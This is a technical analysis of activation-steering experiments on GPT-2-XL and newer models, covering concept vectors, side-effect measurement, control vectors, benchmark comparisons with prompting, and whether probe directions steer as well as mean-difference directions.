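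The success rate also seems sensitive to small changes in the vector. The test of front, middle and end positions used " wedding" instead of " weddings", again at layer 6 with a coefficient of 1 and on the same prompt. An average of 0.70 wedding words per completion means that at most 70% of completions can have contained one. The completions may have been shorter in that test, but if they weren't, dropping the "s" lowered the success rate by at least 20 percentage points.

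Other topics gave much smaller effects. For each of several topics, Turner and colleagues built a vector from a single token, added it with a coefficient of 2 and generated 100 completions of "Did you know that". GPT-3.5 then judged whether each completion was related to the topic. The proportion of related completions rose by 5 to 20 percentage points for every topic except "art". With 100 completions per condition, a rise from 10% to 15% is about one standard error, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, though the largest could not. Weddings therefore look like an unusually favourable case, although the easier prompt and the keyword count may account for some of the difference.

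### The best layer for weddings also disturbs other text

A steered model should give wedding text a higher probability without giving other text a lower one. Turner and colleagues tested this on 300,000 web documents from OpenWebText, half of which contained a wedding word. They moved the vector to layer 16, kept the coefficient at 1, and computed

perplexity ratio = exp(−X),

where X is the average gain in log-probability per token. (The paper prints the formula as −exp(X), which would make every ratio negative.) A ratio below 1 means that steering improved the model's predictions. The ratio fell as the share of wedding words in a document rose, and it stayed close to 1 for documents without any.

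A smaller test used essays that GPT-4 wrote about the wedding and shipping industries. Adding the vector at layer 16 multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding-related sentences and by 0.994 on the others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence was more disruptive. Adding the vector at any layer except layer 0 improved predictions of the wedding essay, but adding it before layer 9 made predictions of the shipping essay clearly worse. The vector improved predictions of the wedding essay without changing those of the shipping essay only from about layer 10 to layer 17.

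Adding the vector at layer 6 makes GPT-2-XL mention weddings most often, with a success rate of over 90%, but it also damages the model's predictions of unrelated text. Adding it at layer 16 avoids this damage but produces fewer mentions.

At layer 6, raising the coefficient made predictions of unrelated text sharply worse. At layer 16, raising it to about 3 kept improving predictions of wedding text without this harm, but larger values began to do damage. The improvement levelled off as the coefficient rose, and subtracting the vector did not have an equally strong opposite effect. The vector therefore does not simply make text more or less about weddings in proportion to its coefficient.

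### Which tokens gain probability

A vector could score well on a keyword count just by making the model repeat "weddings". To check for this, Turner and colleagues took 500 of the web documents, about 500,000 tokens, and compared the log-probability of each token with and without the vector. They then averaged the change for each distinct token that occurred more than 20 times. The table shows some of these averages as ordinary probabilities, using geometric means.

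| Token | Average change in log-probability | Factor | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| bride | +1.623 | 5.1 | 0.13% → 0.65% |
| br | +1.139 | 3.1 | 0.16% → 0.50% |
| wedding | +1.027 | 2.8 | 1.0% → 2.8% |
| weddings | +1.009 | 2.7 | 0.12% → 0.34% |
| OG | +0.868 | 2.4 | 0.0013% → 0.0030% |
| married | +0.859 | 2.4 | 0.99% → 2.3% |
| 08 | +0.705 | 2.0 | 0.0021% → 0.0043% |
| Image | −0.370 | 0.69 | 16% → 11% |

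The paper describes the change for "bride" as a 500% increase, but a gain of 1.623 in natural logarithms is a factor of e^1.623, or 5.07, which is an increase of about 407%.

"Bride" gained more than "weddings", the word that produced the vector, and "dress", "dating" and "marry" gained too. The token "br" also counts as wedding-related because it begins "bridal". The gains of these related words are the best evidence that the vector shifts GPT-2-XL toward a topic and doesn't just insert a word. The tokens that lost most, such as "Image", "Apple" and "BP", have no obvious theme, and their changes were smaller.

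"OG" and "08" have nothing to do with weddings. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, because of superposition, the directions for these tokens overlap with those for wedding words. Noise is an equally good explanation, because both tokens are so improbable that even doubling their probability hardly affects the text, and a token had to occur only 21 times to be included.

On a single prompt, the shift can be concentrated in one word. After "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the vector made "wedding" the most probable next token, while "game", "convention" and "movie" lost probability. "Wedding" contributed 0.781 to the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, and the next largest contribution, from "br", was 0.024.

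These figures also help to explain why predictions on unrelated text barely change. Raising the probability of "wedding" from 1.0% to 2.8% lowers the combined probability of all other tokens by 1.8 percentage points, so on average each loses less than 2% of its probability. On a page about shipping, "wedding" starts far below 1%, so the same proportional increase takes almost nothing from the other tokens. An average over unrelated text can therefore show almost no change even if the model has become somewhat more likely to mention weddings there.

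### Effects on factual knowledge

To test whether the wedding vector damaged GPT-2-XL's general knowledge, Turner and colleagues used 29,774 prompts from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts. For example, the right answer to "A salad spinner is used to remove" is "water". They recorded how often the right answer was among the model's K most probable tokens, for a range of K. The results were almost the same with and without the vector.

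This result is reassuring for a mild vector, but the test covers only the wedding vector, and a ranking can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. Most of the published examples of steered text used larger coefficients, from 3 to 15, some of which probably harmed the model's abilities. Nobody on the project tested reasoning. The paper also reports one odd, unexplained side effect, that steering makes GPT-2-XL worse at predicting runs of null characters.

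### Steering with part of the vector

Turner and colleagues added only the first 10% of the wedding vector's 1,600 coordinates at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4, then the first 20%, and so on up to all of them. For each fraction, they generated 100 completions of each of six prompts and counted the wedding words. They had expected adding half the coordinates to fail, because half the vector should point in a very different direction from the whole.

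Keeping only half of the wedding vector's coordinates changes its direction less than it might seem. If a vector's squared length is spread evenly over its coordinates, the first fraction f of them has a cosine similarity of √f with the whole vector. This is 0.71 for half the coordinates and 0.84 for 70% of them, while two random directions in this space would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero.

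For five of the prompts, the number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly with the fraction of coordinates, starting at around 60%. But for "I went up to my friend and said", the first 70% of the coordinates produced more wedding words than all 1,600. Turner and colleagues suggest that layer 6 detects weddings with a dot product, to which each extra coordinate adds a little. This explains the smooth rise but, they admit, not the peak at 70%, which they take as evidence that the wedding feature aligns with particular coordinates.

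Overshooting seems a simpler explanation for the peak. If the vector's length is again assumed to be spread evenly across its coordinates, the first 70% of them equal 0.7 times the full vector plus an unrelated remainder. Using them is therefore like lowering the coefficient from 4 to 2.8 and adding some noise. Large coefficients at layer 6 are known to disturb the model, which may make it write fewer sensible sentences about weddings. Wedding words also appeared at a smaller fraction for this prompt than for the others, so we would expect it to pass its best fraction first. Running the full vector with a coefficient of 2.8 would test this directly.

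Alternatively, the last 480 coordinates may include one of the few with extreme values, and leaving it out may remove a disturbance unrelated to weddings. The result would then be evidence about GPT-2-XL's coordinates but would show little about how the model represents weddings.

### Love, anger and other selected examples

Without steering, one continuation of "I hate you because" was "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With "Love" minus "Hate" added, the sentence continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". For "I think you're", the continuation was a remark about advertising budgets without steering and a series of insults with "Anger" minus "Calm" added. All three published samples with the anger vector were hostile.

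Turner and colleagues tried various contrast pairs and published only the ones that worked. For most examples, they generated three pairs of completions, each with one steered and one unsteered, and printed the pair they found most compelling. They picked the love example above from 30 attempts because they wanted a striking change without profanity. However, they fixed the sampling settings in advance, and they report that the examples also worked with other random seeds and with settings chosen by an outside researcher. The examples show that such shifts are possible and easy to find, but they don't show how often steering changes the tone.

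Adding a vector made from the word " worst" lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on Yelp reviews of a Las Vegas buffet restaurant. The reduction was largest on negative reviews, smaller on neutral ones and smallest on positive ones, as expected if the vector represents negative sentiment. But at most layers perplexity fell on all three, and even on negative reviews it fell by only about 4%. The vector seems to contain something about reviews in general as well as negative sentiment.

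Some vectors make the model repeat the wording of their prompts. To make GPT-2-XL avoid the subject of injuries, Turner and colleagues subtracted "I talk about people getting hurt" from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and added the result to a story in which a rock was about to hit a child. The steered text repeated the phrase instead of following the instruction. It said the rock "was never talked about" and went on to discuss how people didn't talk about it. The vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" also produced sentences such as "I'm going to talk about weddings a lot in this book".

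A vector meant to change a fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, had mixed results. With "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" added, GPT-2-XL wrote in one sample that people who want to see the tower flock to the Vatican, but in the other two it named Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans. Slight variations on the contrast pair worked much less well. In Llama-1-13B, a later model from Meta, the Eiffel Tower, anger and injury vectors failed, though the love vector still worked.

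### Sentiment scores from OPT and LLaMA-3

Turner and colleagues measured control over sentiment in two Meta models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). Each model had to continue IMDb film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector and used a separate classifier to judge 1,000 continuations in each direction. "Disfluency" in the table is the text's perplexity, measured with an OpenAI model, so lower is better. PREADD and FUDGE are competing methods that adjust the next-token probabilities instead of the activations.

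| Method | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, steered | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| OPT, prompted | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
| OPT with PREADD | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3, steered | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

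Steering raised the success rate in all four comparisons, by 12 to 26 percentage points. It also multiplied disfluency by between 1.5 and 2.7. The unsteered models already turned more than 40% of negative reviews positive, so the steered scores in that direction look more impressive than the gains behind them. (An appendix gives OPT's gain in that direction as 21%, but the table shows 11.9 points.)

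The paper claims the best result so far for turning negative reviews positive, but this depends on LLaMA-3, the newer model. On OPT, where the two methods can be compared directly, PREADD succeeded 62.4% of the time and activation addition 56.4%. The paper also describes PREADD as the only method that beats activation addition at turning positive reviews negative, but FUDGE did so too, with about the same disfluency as steered OPT.

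PREADD's much higher disfluency may partly reflect how its text was sampled. The results taken from other papers used a top-p of 1, which allows very improbable tokens that raise perplexity, while the steered models used 0.3. The two sets of results also used slightly different OpenAI models as scorers. A fair comparison of fluency would need the same settings for every method.

### Vectors that failed

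Turner and colleagues list adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" as a failure. One researcher repeated the comparison, using a coefficient of 5 for the pair, and judged the texts without knowing which vector had produced them. "Love" alone gave the more loving text 15 times and the pair 12 times, and each gave the more coherent text 13 times. Turner replied that the evidence for pairing came from early tests with other vectors and that there was no specific experiment to cite. The advantage of subtracting "Hate" is therefore doubtful, though subtracting an opposite may still help in general.

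Whether a vector works can depend on capital letters and spaces in the pair of prompts used to make it. "Anger" minus "Calm" made GPT-2-XL's text hostile, while " anger" minus "calm" had little effect with the same coefficient of 10. The two vectors were about the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference. If both pairs isolated a general direction for anger, they should have had similar effects.

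The vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" reduced GPT-2-XL's output to broken sentences at a coefficient of 100, yet the anger vector left the text fluent, though hardly angry, even at 2,000. LayerNorm partly explains this. At either strength the vector replaces almost all the information at the positions it covers, and after rescaling there is little difference between 100 and 2,000. The effect then depends on which positions are covered. The wedding vector covered "went up to my friend and", which was most of the prompt. The anger vector covered only the first word and comma of "Yesterday, my dog died. Today, I got denied for a raise. I'm feeling", so nearly all the relevant information was still available to the model.

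A vector also failed to convey a rule. Turner and colleagues took a prompt in which the speaker always follows the word "goose" with a scream, subtracted "I can say goose", and added the resulting vector to a passage about geese in New York. The text became a jumble of threats and stretched-out syllables that somewhat resembled screaming, but the model did not follow the rule. The long vector also replaced much of the passage's opening, so the test can't show whether the model missed the rule because vectors can't convey rules or because this one damaged the passage.

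The project's attempt to make GPT-2-XL write in French also failed. After about an hour of trying, the best result from adding "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" was a text that described an "appelle" as a mare. Another researcher soon got GPT-2 small to produce text that looked French but made no sense, using a vector that combined activations from many sentences that switch from English to French partway through. GPT-2 small did no better when continuing a French prompt without steering, so the problem there was the model's poor French rather than the vector.

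## Choosing controls and scoring the steered text

If GPT-2 writes more cheerful text after we add a sentiment vector, the vector may have moved the activations along a direction for sentiment. But there are other possible explanations, and no single control rules out all of them. Perhaps any vector of that length would have changed the text. Perhaps the vector works like an extra word in the prompt, or an ordinary prompt would do just as well. The text might also have become incoherent but still contain enough happy words to score highly.

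| Rival explanation | Control | Result that supports the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any push of that size would do | Random vectors of the same length | They shift sentiment about as much |
| The vector only inserts a word | The word's embedding at the same layer, or the word itself in the prompt | Either has the same effects as the vector |
| A prompt would do as well | The best prompt anyone can write for the task | It shifts sentiment as much, with no more side effects |
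| The scorer counts keywords in broken text | Separate scores for fluency and relevance | The concept score rises while the others collapse |

If a prompt worked as well as the vector, the vector's effect would still be real, but there would be little practical reason to use the vector.

### Random vectors in GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues drew the entries of a random vector from a normal distribution and rescaled it to the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at each token position. At this length, equivalent to a coefficient of 1, the random vector made little visible difference to the text over many runs. At ten times this length, the strength at which the anger vector had made the text hostile, a random vector did change the output. For example, the model began to call Shrek, a male character, "she". The text remained about as coherent as unsteered text, and Turner and colleagues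 mention no increase in anger. This is reasonable evidence that the anger vector's size alone did not cause the hostility, although nobody scored the completions.

They also ran dozens of prompts through the model and compared its next-token predictions with and without each vector. The random vector generally produced a larger KL divergence than the anger vector, even though it hardly affected the text. To see how this can happen, suppose a random vector lowers the most probable token from 40% to 32% and raises the others in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.014, but a sampler that keeps only the top 30% of the probability still picks that token every time. An anger vector that triples the probability of an insult, from 1% to 3%, produces a KL divergence of only 0.009.

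Turner and colleagues infer that the anger vector has more targeted effects. They may be right, but a small total change could also mean that the vector's effect is weak. To show targeting, they would need to break down the divergence by token, as they did for the wedding vector, and find that angry words account for most of it. The comparison also seems to use a coefficient of 1, while the hostile text was generated with a coefficient of 10.

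A random vector can also be made from random text. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for spaces from those for the string "fdsajl; fs" and rescaled the result to the anger vector's length. At a coefficient of 1,000, GPT-2-XL stopped producing grammatical English, whereas its text stayed fluent with the anger vector at 2,000. But the nonsense string probably splits into more tokens than "Anger" does, so the difference may arise because the string's vector overwrote more of the prompt.

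### Testing whether the vector is an inserted word

Turner and colleagues first took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" and added it at layer 20, which made the text barely angrier, if at all. When they instead used the difference between the two prompts' activations just before layer 2, the completions became noticeably angrier. The effect was inconsistent, with some samples being insults and others calling the reader a very nice person. The first two layers therefore contribute a good deal to the vector's effect.

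Early activations are short, so they also magnified the layer-2 vector by about 2.9 to match the length of the layer-20 vector. The magnified vector worked better than the original but still not as well as the layer-20 vector. Length therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from what layers 2 to 19 compute. We would need to magnify the embedding difference in the same way before concluding that it points in the wrong direction for steering.

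Another test puts the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead of adding the wedding vector. This multiplied GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 0.890 on the wedding essay and 1.132 on the shipping essay, compared with 0.875 and 0.994 for adding the vector at layer 16. Perplexity curves for a Wikipedia description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread had the same shape as the curve for the shipping essay.

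At layer 16, the vector does not act like an extra word, since the word made predictions of unrelated text 13% worse and the vector did not. Before layer 9, however, the wedding vector also made predictions of the shipping essay worse, so an early vector may act more like an inserted word than a later one does. The test also doesn't show whether a good prompt would beat the vector, because someone who wanted text about weddings would write a fuller prompt than the single word "weddings".

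### Which random direction is fair

Turner and colleagues' first random vector was isotropic: every direction in the residual stream was equally likely. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so an isotropic vector mostly points in directions along which activations vary little. To test how much this matters, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added vectors of increasing length to the stream just before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, at every position in about 2 million tokens of web text. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and altered next-token predictions.

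Their main alternative uses the covariance matrix of real activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They drew two artificial activations, x₁ and x₂, from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and took the direction of

x₁ − x₂.

On average, these covariance-matched directions changed the predictions more than isotropic ones of the same length. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched directions. A steering vector made from a contrast pair is also a difference between two real activations, so an isotropic direction is too weak a control. In GPT-2 small, even the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts would usually have a larger effect.

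The choice of control most clearly changes the conclusion for sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large learned set. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions from all the autoencoders they tested changed GPT-2's predictions more than isotropic directions did. Compared with the covariance-matched control, directions from some autoencoders had larger effects and others had smaller ones. Replacing an activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy had also seemed puzzlingly harmful, doing far more damage than a random error of the same size. At layer 6, however, it did about as much damage as a covariance-matched error.

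They also found a flaw in a control from earlier work, which moved each activation x toward another activation y. Moving a fraction f of the way gives

(1 − f)x + fy,

so this control shrinks the original activation as well as adding something new. Two real activations at layer 6 are about 82 apart on average, so a push of length 41 toward another activation halves the original. Directions of this kind changed the predictions more than directions that left the original alone. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to pushes toward activations that the model itself generated than to random directions, and part of that difference may have the same cause. Activation addition does not subtract the original activation, so its controls shouldn't either.

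GPT-2's response also depends on the strength of the added vector. On average, the response barely changes at low strengths and then rises roughly linearly. Neither a steering vector nor a random one will do much at low strengths, so a comparison between them should use the strength at which the steering vector works. Lee and Heimersheim note that the pattern was less clear-cut in individual examples.

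Their ordering is the reverse of the one in GPT-2-XL, where an isotropic vector disturbed the predictions more than the anger vector did. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in the model, the layer and the number of positions changed, and the anger vector is only one vector. But we can't assume that an isotropic vector is always the weaker control.

A researcher can easily make matched controls for a mean-difference vector by shuffling the labels "positive" and "negative" among the same texts, recomputing the mean difference and rescaling it to the original length. With many texts, the shuffled vectors have nearly the same distribution of directions as covariance-matched ones, because each is a difference between two averages from one pool. Some will point slightly toward positive sentiment and some slightly away, so the researcher needs many of them. Another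 useful control is a vector built in the same way for an unrelated concept, such as verb tense. If that vector makes the text as cheerful as the sentiment vector does, the effect has little to do with sentiment.

### A random direction that was not neutral

Even a random vector can change the score. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to change how many events in a story alter the relationships between characters. Each story was generated in four versions from the same random seed: one with no steering, one with the "social" direction added, one with it subtracted, and one with a random direction of the same length at right angles to it. GPT-6 Sol labelled the events without information about which version they came from. Each condition had 100 stories at each steering strength.

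The table gives the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths.

| Comparison | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added, against no steering | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Direction subtracted, against no steering | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Random direction, against no steering | −6.58 | −7.81 |
| Direction added, against random | +23.70 | +33.88 |
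| Direction subtracted, against random | −17.78 | −24.88 |

The random vector lowered the share about a quarter as much as subtracting the social direction did. If disturbing this model tends to make its stories less social, then a comparison with unsteered text exaggerates the effect of subtracting the direction and understates the effect of adding it. Compared with the random vector, adding the social direction still made the stories more social, and subtracting it still made them less so. But Jung and colleagues used only one random vector, so we can't tell whether another would have lowered the share too.

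Their pilot with Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, shows why a test needs to both add and subtract the direction. At strength 8, the social share fell by 13.88 points when they subtracted the direction and by 11.68 points when they added it. Subtraction alone would have looked like a success. The text had broken down in 29 of the 30 stories after subtraction and in 22 of the 30 after addition. At strengths 16 and 32, every steered story was broken and contained no events, which the scoring rule counted as a social share of zero.

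The random direction of the same length broke none of the Gemma stories. A researcher who subtracted the tested direction and used only the random control would have found a large, specific but misleading effect.

### Scoring the concept

Keyword counts are easy to compute and repeat, but they miss some on-topic text and can be high for incoherent text. Turner and colleagues counted nine wedding-related words, which did not include "ceremony" or "reception". When they tested where to add the vector, the position with the highest count was the only one that produced incoherent text.

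A trained classifier can recognise sentiment without relying on a fixed list. The sentiment scores for OPT and LLaMA-3 came from SiEBERT, a model trained on labelled text. Such a classifier must label even nonsense as positive or negative, so an incoherent completion full of praise can count as a success.

A language model used as a judge can take more of the text into account, but its labels need checking. Jung and colleagues had three people review GPT-6 Sol's annotations of 30 OLMo stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of the events the model had found. For the social label, the model and the human majority agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These stories were all unsteered, though, and a judge may be less reliable on text that steering has damaged. For GPT-2, people should therefore also check a sample of the steered completions,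 without knowing which vector produced them.

### Scoring everything else

Researchers often measure fluency by the perplexity of the steered text under a second model. Repetitive text can score well on this measure, because a sentence that has already appeared five times is easy to predict. The share of repeated four-token sequences is a useful second check, and Jung and colleagues recorded it for their stories.

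Relevance needs its own score because fluent text on the right topic can still ignore the prompt. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Experiments in evaluating steering vectors* objected that the steered completions were monomaniacal. After a sentence about science as an antidote to superstition, the model produced a disclaimer about not being a wedding expert.

Turner and colleagues measured relevance by the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the prompt and the continuation. When they steered LLaMA-3 to follow negative film reviews with positive text, the similarity fell from 0.426 to 0.275. The drop is hard to interpret, because praise may be less similar to a complaint than further criticism would be, even if it discusses the same film. Asking a judge only whether the continuation is about the same subject would avoid this problem.

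KL divergence is a more sensitive measure of side effects than generated text, but it doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. It should therefore be computed on text where the concept is irrelevant, such as encyclopedia articles for a sentiment vector. The choice of token positions also matters. Turner and colleagues left out predictions at the positions where they added the vector because those predictions are often strange. This is reasonable when the vector is added only at the start of a prompt, but if it is added at every position, the rule excludes every prediction.

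### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, combined several of these scores in one benchmark. They steered two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, toward 500 concepts. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and evaluated it on the other five. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

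3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction, with scores of 2, 0 and 2, gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and this prompt came before the instruction. The table shows scores averaged over both models and two layers of each.

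| Method | Overall score, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction found by gradient descent | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.165 |

A badly chosen strength can't explain a gap this large between prompting and the mean difference, because Wu and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each concept. Stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 against 0.698, but fell well behind in the larger one. We can't tell from averages like these how often a method works, since a score of 0.239 could come from mediocre answers throughout, or from perfect answers 12% of the time and zeros otherwise.

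Prompting did worse than steering at reducing toxicity in OPT, a model that Meta had not trained to follow instructions. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, Turner and colleagues reduced OPT's average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, whereas the prompted version scored 0.200. But the prompted figure came from an earlier paper with looser sampling settings, and the prompted text was about six times as disfluent as the unsteered text, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a good prompt could do.

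GPT-2 continues text instead of following instructions, which makes it more like OPT than Gemma. An instruction such as "be positive" is therefore a poor control. A better control is an opening that naturally leads to cheerful text, such as a sentence from a delighted customer.

### A protocol for one sentiment vector

Suppose we have a mean-difference sentiment vector for GPT-2 small, built from sentences about films. The following test would cover the four rival explanations with modest effort.

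1. Write 300 neutral openings that have nothing to do with films, such as "The hotel room was". Use 100 of them for tuning and keep 200 for the final test.
2. Fix a side-effect budget before generating anything. An average KL divergence of 0.02 per token on Wikipedia text is fairly strict: it is the cost of moving an even choice between two tokens to 60–40.
3. Choose the layer and coefficient on the tuning openings, keeping both signs within the budget. Choose the best positive and negative prompts from ten candidates of each kind on the same openings, with the same budget.
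4. Make the controls: 20 shuffled-label vectors of the same length, a verb-tense vector, and the difference between the average embeddings of the positive and negative sentences, added at the chosen layer. If the shuffled vectors cause less KL divergence than the sentiment vector, lengthen them until they match it and test them again.
5. Generate three completions of 40 tokens for each test opening, using the same three sampling seeds in every condition. Run every vector with both signs, and include unsteered text and both prompts.
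6. Mix the completions together and remove their labels. Score sentiment, fluency and relevance separately, and have people check a random sample from every condition.
7. Publish all the completions with their scores, including the broken ones.

The first round has 49 conditions of 600 completions each, or about 1.2 million tokens, which takes little compute with GPT-2 small. Each opening should count as one observation, because three completions of the same opening tend to be alike. With 200 openings, a share near 50% has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Treating all 600 completions as independent would understate the error at 2.0 points.

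Suppose 50% of the unsteered completions are positive, and the share rises to 66% when the vector is added and falls to 35% when it is subtracted, a difference of 31 points. If the largest difference for any of the 20 shuffled vectors is 12 points, the sentiment vector ranks first of 21, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. A claim at the 1% level would need 99 shuffled vectors. If the prompts produce a difference of 40 points within the same budget, the vector works, but prompting works better. If adding and subtracting the vector both lower the positive share, as both lowered the social share in Gemma, the vector has failed, however large the changes are.

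## Whether the direction that detects a concept best also steers best

Evidence from newer models suggests that a direction that detects a concept more accurately is often less effective for steering. A trained probe's direction usually detects sentiment more accurately than the mean difference that the protocol above starts from, but adding it may steer the model less well.

### Why the two directions differ

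Suppose positive texts have an average activation of (1, 0.5) and negative texts (−1, −0.5), so the mean difference is (2, 1). Within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. The class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate, which is one standard deviation, and by 1 in the second, which is two. The second coordinate therefore predicts a text's sentiment better, even though its means are closer together.

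The Fisher discriminant allows for this by dividing by the within-class covariance Σ, the matrix that records how activations vary among texts of the same class:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference. Here w is (2/4, 1/0.25), or (0.5, 4), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with the mean difference. The separation between the classes along a direction w, in standard deviations, is

(w · Δμ) / √(wᵀΣw).

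This is 1.24 along the mean difference and 2.24 along the discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.94 for the discriminant, and no other score can have a higher AUROC than the discriminant.

For steering, adding the mean difference to the average negative activation gives exactly the average positive one. If we instead move along the discriminant until its score matches that of the average positive text, the step is (0.15, 1.23) and ends at (−0.85, 0.73). The first coordinate has then covered only 8% of the distance between the class averages, while the second has overshot by 23%. This step does almost nothing if later layers take sentiment from the first coordinate, but the discriminant is the more efficient direction if they take it from the second. We can't determine which is true from statistics about the activations.

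Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give one reason to expect the mean difference to steer better. Over a balanced mix of positive and negative texts, the two coordinates have covariances of 4.5 and 2.25 with the discriminant's score. These values are proportional to the coordinates of the mean difference, and would be for any within-class covariance. So when the score rises in ordinary text, the activation tends to shift along the mean difference, and the later layers have presumably learned to respond to such shifts.

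We can also choose a direction between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix, so λ is added to every variance before the division. At λ = 0 this is the Fisher discriminant. When λ is very large, it swamps the differences between the variances, every coordinate is divided by nearly the same number, and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the example, the family looks like this:

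| λ | Cosine similarity with the mean difference | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | 0.55 | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 2.125 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 1 | 1.24 | 0.81 |

The two variances average 2.125. Sadeghi and Becker call this average τ and use it as the unit for λ, because the scale of activations differs greatly between models.

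With real activations, the estimated covariance has no inverse if there are fewer texts than dimensions. For example, the 55 adjectives used to compute the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small can vary around their two class averages in at most 53 of the 768 dimensions. As λ shrinks, w_λ approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside those 53 dimensions. This direction separates the training texts perfectly, since all texts of the same class get the same score, but it may do poorly on new ones. The best probe for new texts therefore usually has a λ above zero.

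### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions from this family in three instruction-tuned models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. For sentiment, they used the log-odds of positive versus negative words after the start of a Yelp review followed by the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

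A direction could seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more, so all directions were compared at the same KL divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. The KL limits were between 0.0013 and 0.0028, roughly a tenth of the 0.02 in the protocol above, so the results apply to gentle steering.

Detection worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference detected truthfulness barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding it changed the answers.

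A repeat of the comparison at ten depths in each model used six directions instead of 14. The directions that steered best were nearer the mean difference than those that detected best in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference barely steered the model. Each comparison was between ranges of directions within one standard error of the best, and a combination could count as a success even if the ranges for detection and steering overlapped, as they did in four of the 59 cases. The 60 combinations are far from independent, because they come from only three models and neighbouring layers tend to be similar.

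Most of the pattern follows from a simple assumption, that only the part of the added vector along the mean difference changes the model's answers. The effect of w_λ, relative to that of the mean difference, should then be

(length of w_λ's push / length of the mean difference's push) × cosine similarity,

with both pushes at the same side effect. At λ = τ, the cosine similarity was 0.25 to 0.46 and the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, so the probe should steer about a third to two thirds as strongly. These predictions matched the shape of the measured curves well, with correlations of at least 0.91. They were too low for Gemma, and for sentiment in the other two models, so other parts of the vector must also have some effect.

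The mean difference was not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the mean difference, even though Sadeghi and Becker tested it on different reviews from those they used to choose it. But they had built the directions from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. They therefore ran a second version in which the sentiment probe was applied to the steering prompt itself and truthfulness used one template for both tasks. The table shows the effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect.

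| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen direction | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
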